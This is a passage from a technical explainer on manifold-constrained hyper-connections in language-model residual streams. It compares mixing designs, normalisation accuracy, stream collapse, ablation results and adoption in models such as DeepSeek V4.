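| MMLU (knowledge) | 59.0 | 63.0 | 63.4 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 78.5 | 79.9 | 80.5 |
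| TriviaQA (facts) | 54.3 | 56.3 | 57.6 |

The average is 53.1 for the ordinary model, 56.7 for the unconstrained one and 57.6 for mHC. The unconstrained model therefore achieved about 80% of mHC's improvement over the ordinary model, despite its loss surge and its gain of 3,000.

mHC added 6.7% to the training time, after DeepSeek had written special GPU programs for it. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, also used optimised programs and measured about 7% for their widest models, but 27% for their narrowest.

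### Did the mixing cause the loss surge?

DeepSeek's explanation is plausible, but mHC differs from the original hyper-connections in more than the mixing constraint. It keeps the read and write weights positive, whereas the original allows negative ones. It also calculates all its weights from the four streams together instead of from each stream separately. Either change could have helped to stabilise training.

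Xie and colleagues plotted the gain by layer, not by training step, so it is also unclear whether the gain rose before the loss did. Unstable gradients could have pushed the mixing matrices to large values. With one reported run per version, there is no way to tell how often hyper-connections would fail at this size.

Experiments on small models give DeepSeek's account some support. *mHC-lite* (Yang and Gao, 2026) found that unconstrained hyper-connections lowered the loss of models with 6 and 12 layers but not those with 24, while mHC still lowered the loss at 24 layers. This is consistent with the harm growing with depth, although the deeper models were also wider.

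Other results are evidence against it. Zhang and colleagues trained mHC models with 15 billion parameters and replaced only the doubly stochastic matrices with unconstrained ones. The loss fell slightly, from 1.659 to 1.657, and the average benchmark score rose from 55.0 to 56.2. They also trained models with 230 billion parameters at ten times the usual learning rate to provoke instability. The mHC model's gradients spiked to about 1.9 million, although its mixing matrices can amplify very little. A version with four streams but no mixing remained stable.

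DeepSeek's run shows that training can drive the product of the mixing matrices to a gain in the thousands, and that a package of changes including the constraint prevented this. The gain may have caused the surge, but to test that, someone would have to repeat the run several times with only the constraint removed and record the gain throughout training.

### When 20 rounds are not enough

Yang and Gao examined the mixing matrices of trained mHC models token by token, because averaging over tokens can hide extreme cases. The column sums of single matrices were off by up to 100%. The errors accumulated over 24 layers, and the column sums of the product were off by up to 220%, a backward gain of 3.2. In about 28% of cases, the algorithm's largest input was at least 10^13 times its smallest, which can make convergence extremely slow.

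Convergence also depends on σ, the largest gain of the finished matrix for differences between streams. According to *The Birkhoff Geometry of Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, each round multiplies the remaining error by σ² once the algorithm is close to its result. In the example above, σ is 1/3, so the error in the column sums falls ninefold per round, from 0.10 to 0.01. At σ = 0.99, all 20 rounds would remove only about a third of the error. The algorithm is therefore least accurate for matrices that keep some difference between the streams almost intact.

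This affects forward errors only mildly. The algorithm normalises the rows last, so they sum to one almost exactly. With column sums of up to 3.2, the length of an error can then grow by a factor of at most √3.2, or about 1.8.

Two replacements avoid the approximation. Yang and Gao build each matrix directly as a weighted average of the 24 permutations of four streams. In their 24-layer models, this gave the same loss as mHC on one dataset (3.198) and a slightly lower loss on another (3.185 against 3.204). The computation grows quickly with more streams, since eight streams have 40,320 permutations.

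Dandachi and Diggs-Galligan (2026), in *go-mHC*, square the entries of an orthogonal matrix. Every row and column of an orthogonal matrix has length one, so the squares in each row and column sum to one. A rotation by 30 degrees, for example, gives [0.75, 0.25; 0.25, 0.75]. Matrices of this kind are called orthostochastic. With three or more streams, some doubly stochastic matrices are not orthostochastic, so *go-mHC* uses a larger orthogonal matrix, divides it into blocks and adds up the squares within each block. Larger blocks cover more of the doubly stochastic matrices. The computation grows only with the cube of the number of streams, but the largest language model tested in the paper had 30 million parameters.

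### Streams that become alike

Doubly stochastic mixing can shrink the differences between streams but never enlarge them. *oHC* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this shrinkage in a model with 3.9 billion parameters. Over 24 mixing steps, the product of the matrices shrank differences to as little as 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ of their original size. The streams did not become identical, because the branches kept writing different amounts to each, but their average cosine similarity was 0.81, compared with 0.66 without mixing.

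Liu, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, found nearly the opposite problem in their 28-layer model with 0.75 billion parameters. The learned matrices stayed so close to the identity that the streams hardly mixed. The researchers suggest that this happens because mixing would erase the differences between the streams.

The disagreement may arise because the matrices started from different values and training left them fairly close to those values. Guo and colleagues began with every entry equal to ¼, which erases all differences in a single step, while Liu and colleagues began near the identity.

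Both groups propose matrices with negative entries. Liu and colleagues keep the row and column sums at one and the operator norm at one, which they call a spectral sphere. The average of the streams still passes through unchanged, but the network has more freedom to choose which differences between streams to preserve. Liu and colleagues report better benchmark scores than with mHC. Guo and colleagues object that differences still fade in this design because their gains stay strictly below one.

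Their own solution uses rotations, which have a gain of exactly 1 in every direction. A rotation can also turn content that all the streams share into differences between them, but then the average no longer passes through unchanged, and the network loses the path that mHC was designed to restore. The following table gives their results in bits per byte, which measure how badly a model predicts the correct answers to benchmark questions.

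| Mixing | Bits per byte |
|---|---|
| Single stream | 1.092 |
| Four streams, doubly stochastic | 1.080 |
| Four streams, no mixing | 1.072 |
| Four streams, rotation | 1.053 |

Two runs that differed only in their random seed gave a standard deviation of 0.0065. The difference between doubly stochastic mixing and no mixing could therefore be due to chance, but the advantage of rotations is harder to explain by chance. All these models were the same size.

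### Is the mixing useful at all?

Xie and colleagues had concluded that mixing was the most valuable part of hyper-connections. Unconstrained mixing alone reduced the loss by 0.022, and adding learned read and write weights brought the total reduction to 0.027. But they added the mixing first and did not test the learned weights without it.

Zhang and colleagues did, in their 15-billion-parameter models.

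| Read and write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | None | 1.678 |
| Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Fixed | Unconstrained | 1.660 |
| Learned | Doubly stochastic | 1.659 |
| Fixed | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |

Learned weights without mixing worked as well as unconstrained mixing with fixed weights. Doubly stochastic mixing with fixed weights brought no benefit because it leaves the average of the streams unchanged. With fixed weights, every branch reads that average and writes the same update to all the streams. If the output also depends only on the average, the network computes exactly what an ordinary residual network would, whatever the mixing matrices are.

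The streams' contributions also overlap. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) deleted two of the four streams in a 781-million-parameter mHC model, then restored one of them. Restoring it undid 58% to 84% of the change in the model's predictions, depending on the pair.

### Models that adopted the method

DeepSeek used mHC in its two V4 models, one with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers, the other with 1.6 trillion parameters and 61 layers. Both have four streams and use 20 rounds of normalisation. mHC limits the gain of the residual path, but DeepSeek (2026) reports that loss spikes still occurred during training, always together with extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. DeepSeek suppressed the spikes by clipping these values and by choosing each token's experts with slightly older weights.

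A write weight acts like a branch scale, and in mHC it can be as large as 2. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) reports that in a 53-layer model with 314 billion parameters, write weights above 1 repeatedly amplified the branch outputs, and extreme values accumulated from layer to layer. The developers gradually lowered the maximum from 2 to 1 during training. Peng and colleagues saw a related pattern in their smaller model, where the write weights grew with depth while the mixing matrices and read weights stayed stable.

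Zhang and colleagues note that Tencent chose the version without mixing for its Hy4 preview model. They developed a similar design that also reads and writes the streams less often, which reduced the extra training time from 7% to 2.4% in their widest models. In both designs the mixing matrix is the identity, so the residual path again carries every error forward with a gain of exactly one.
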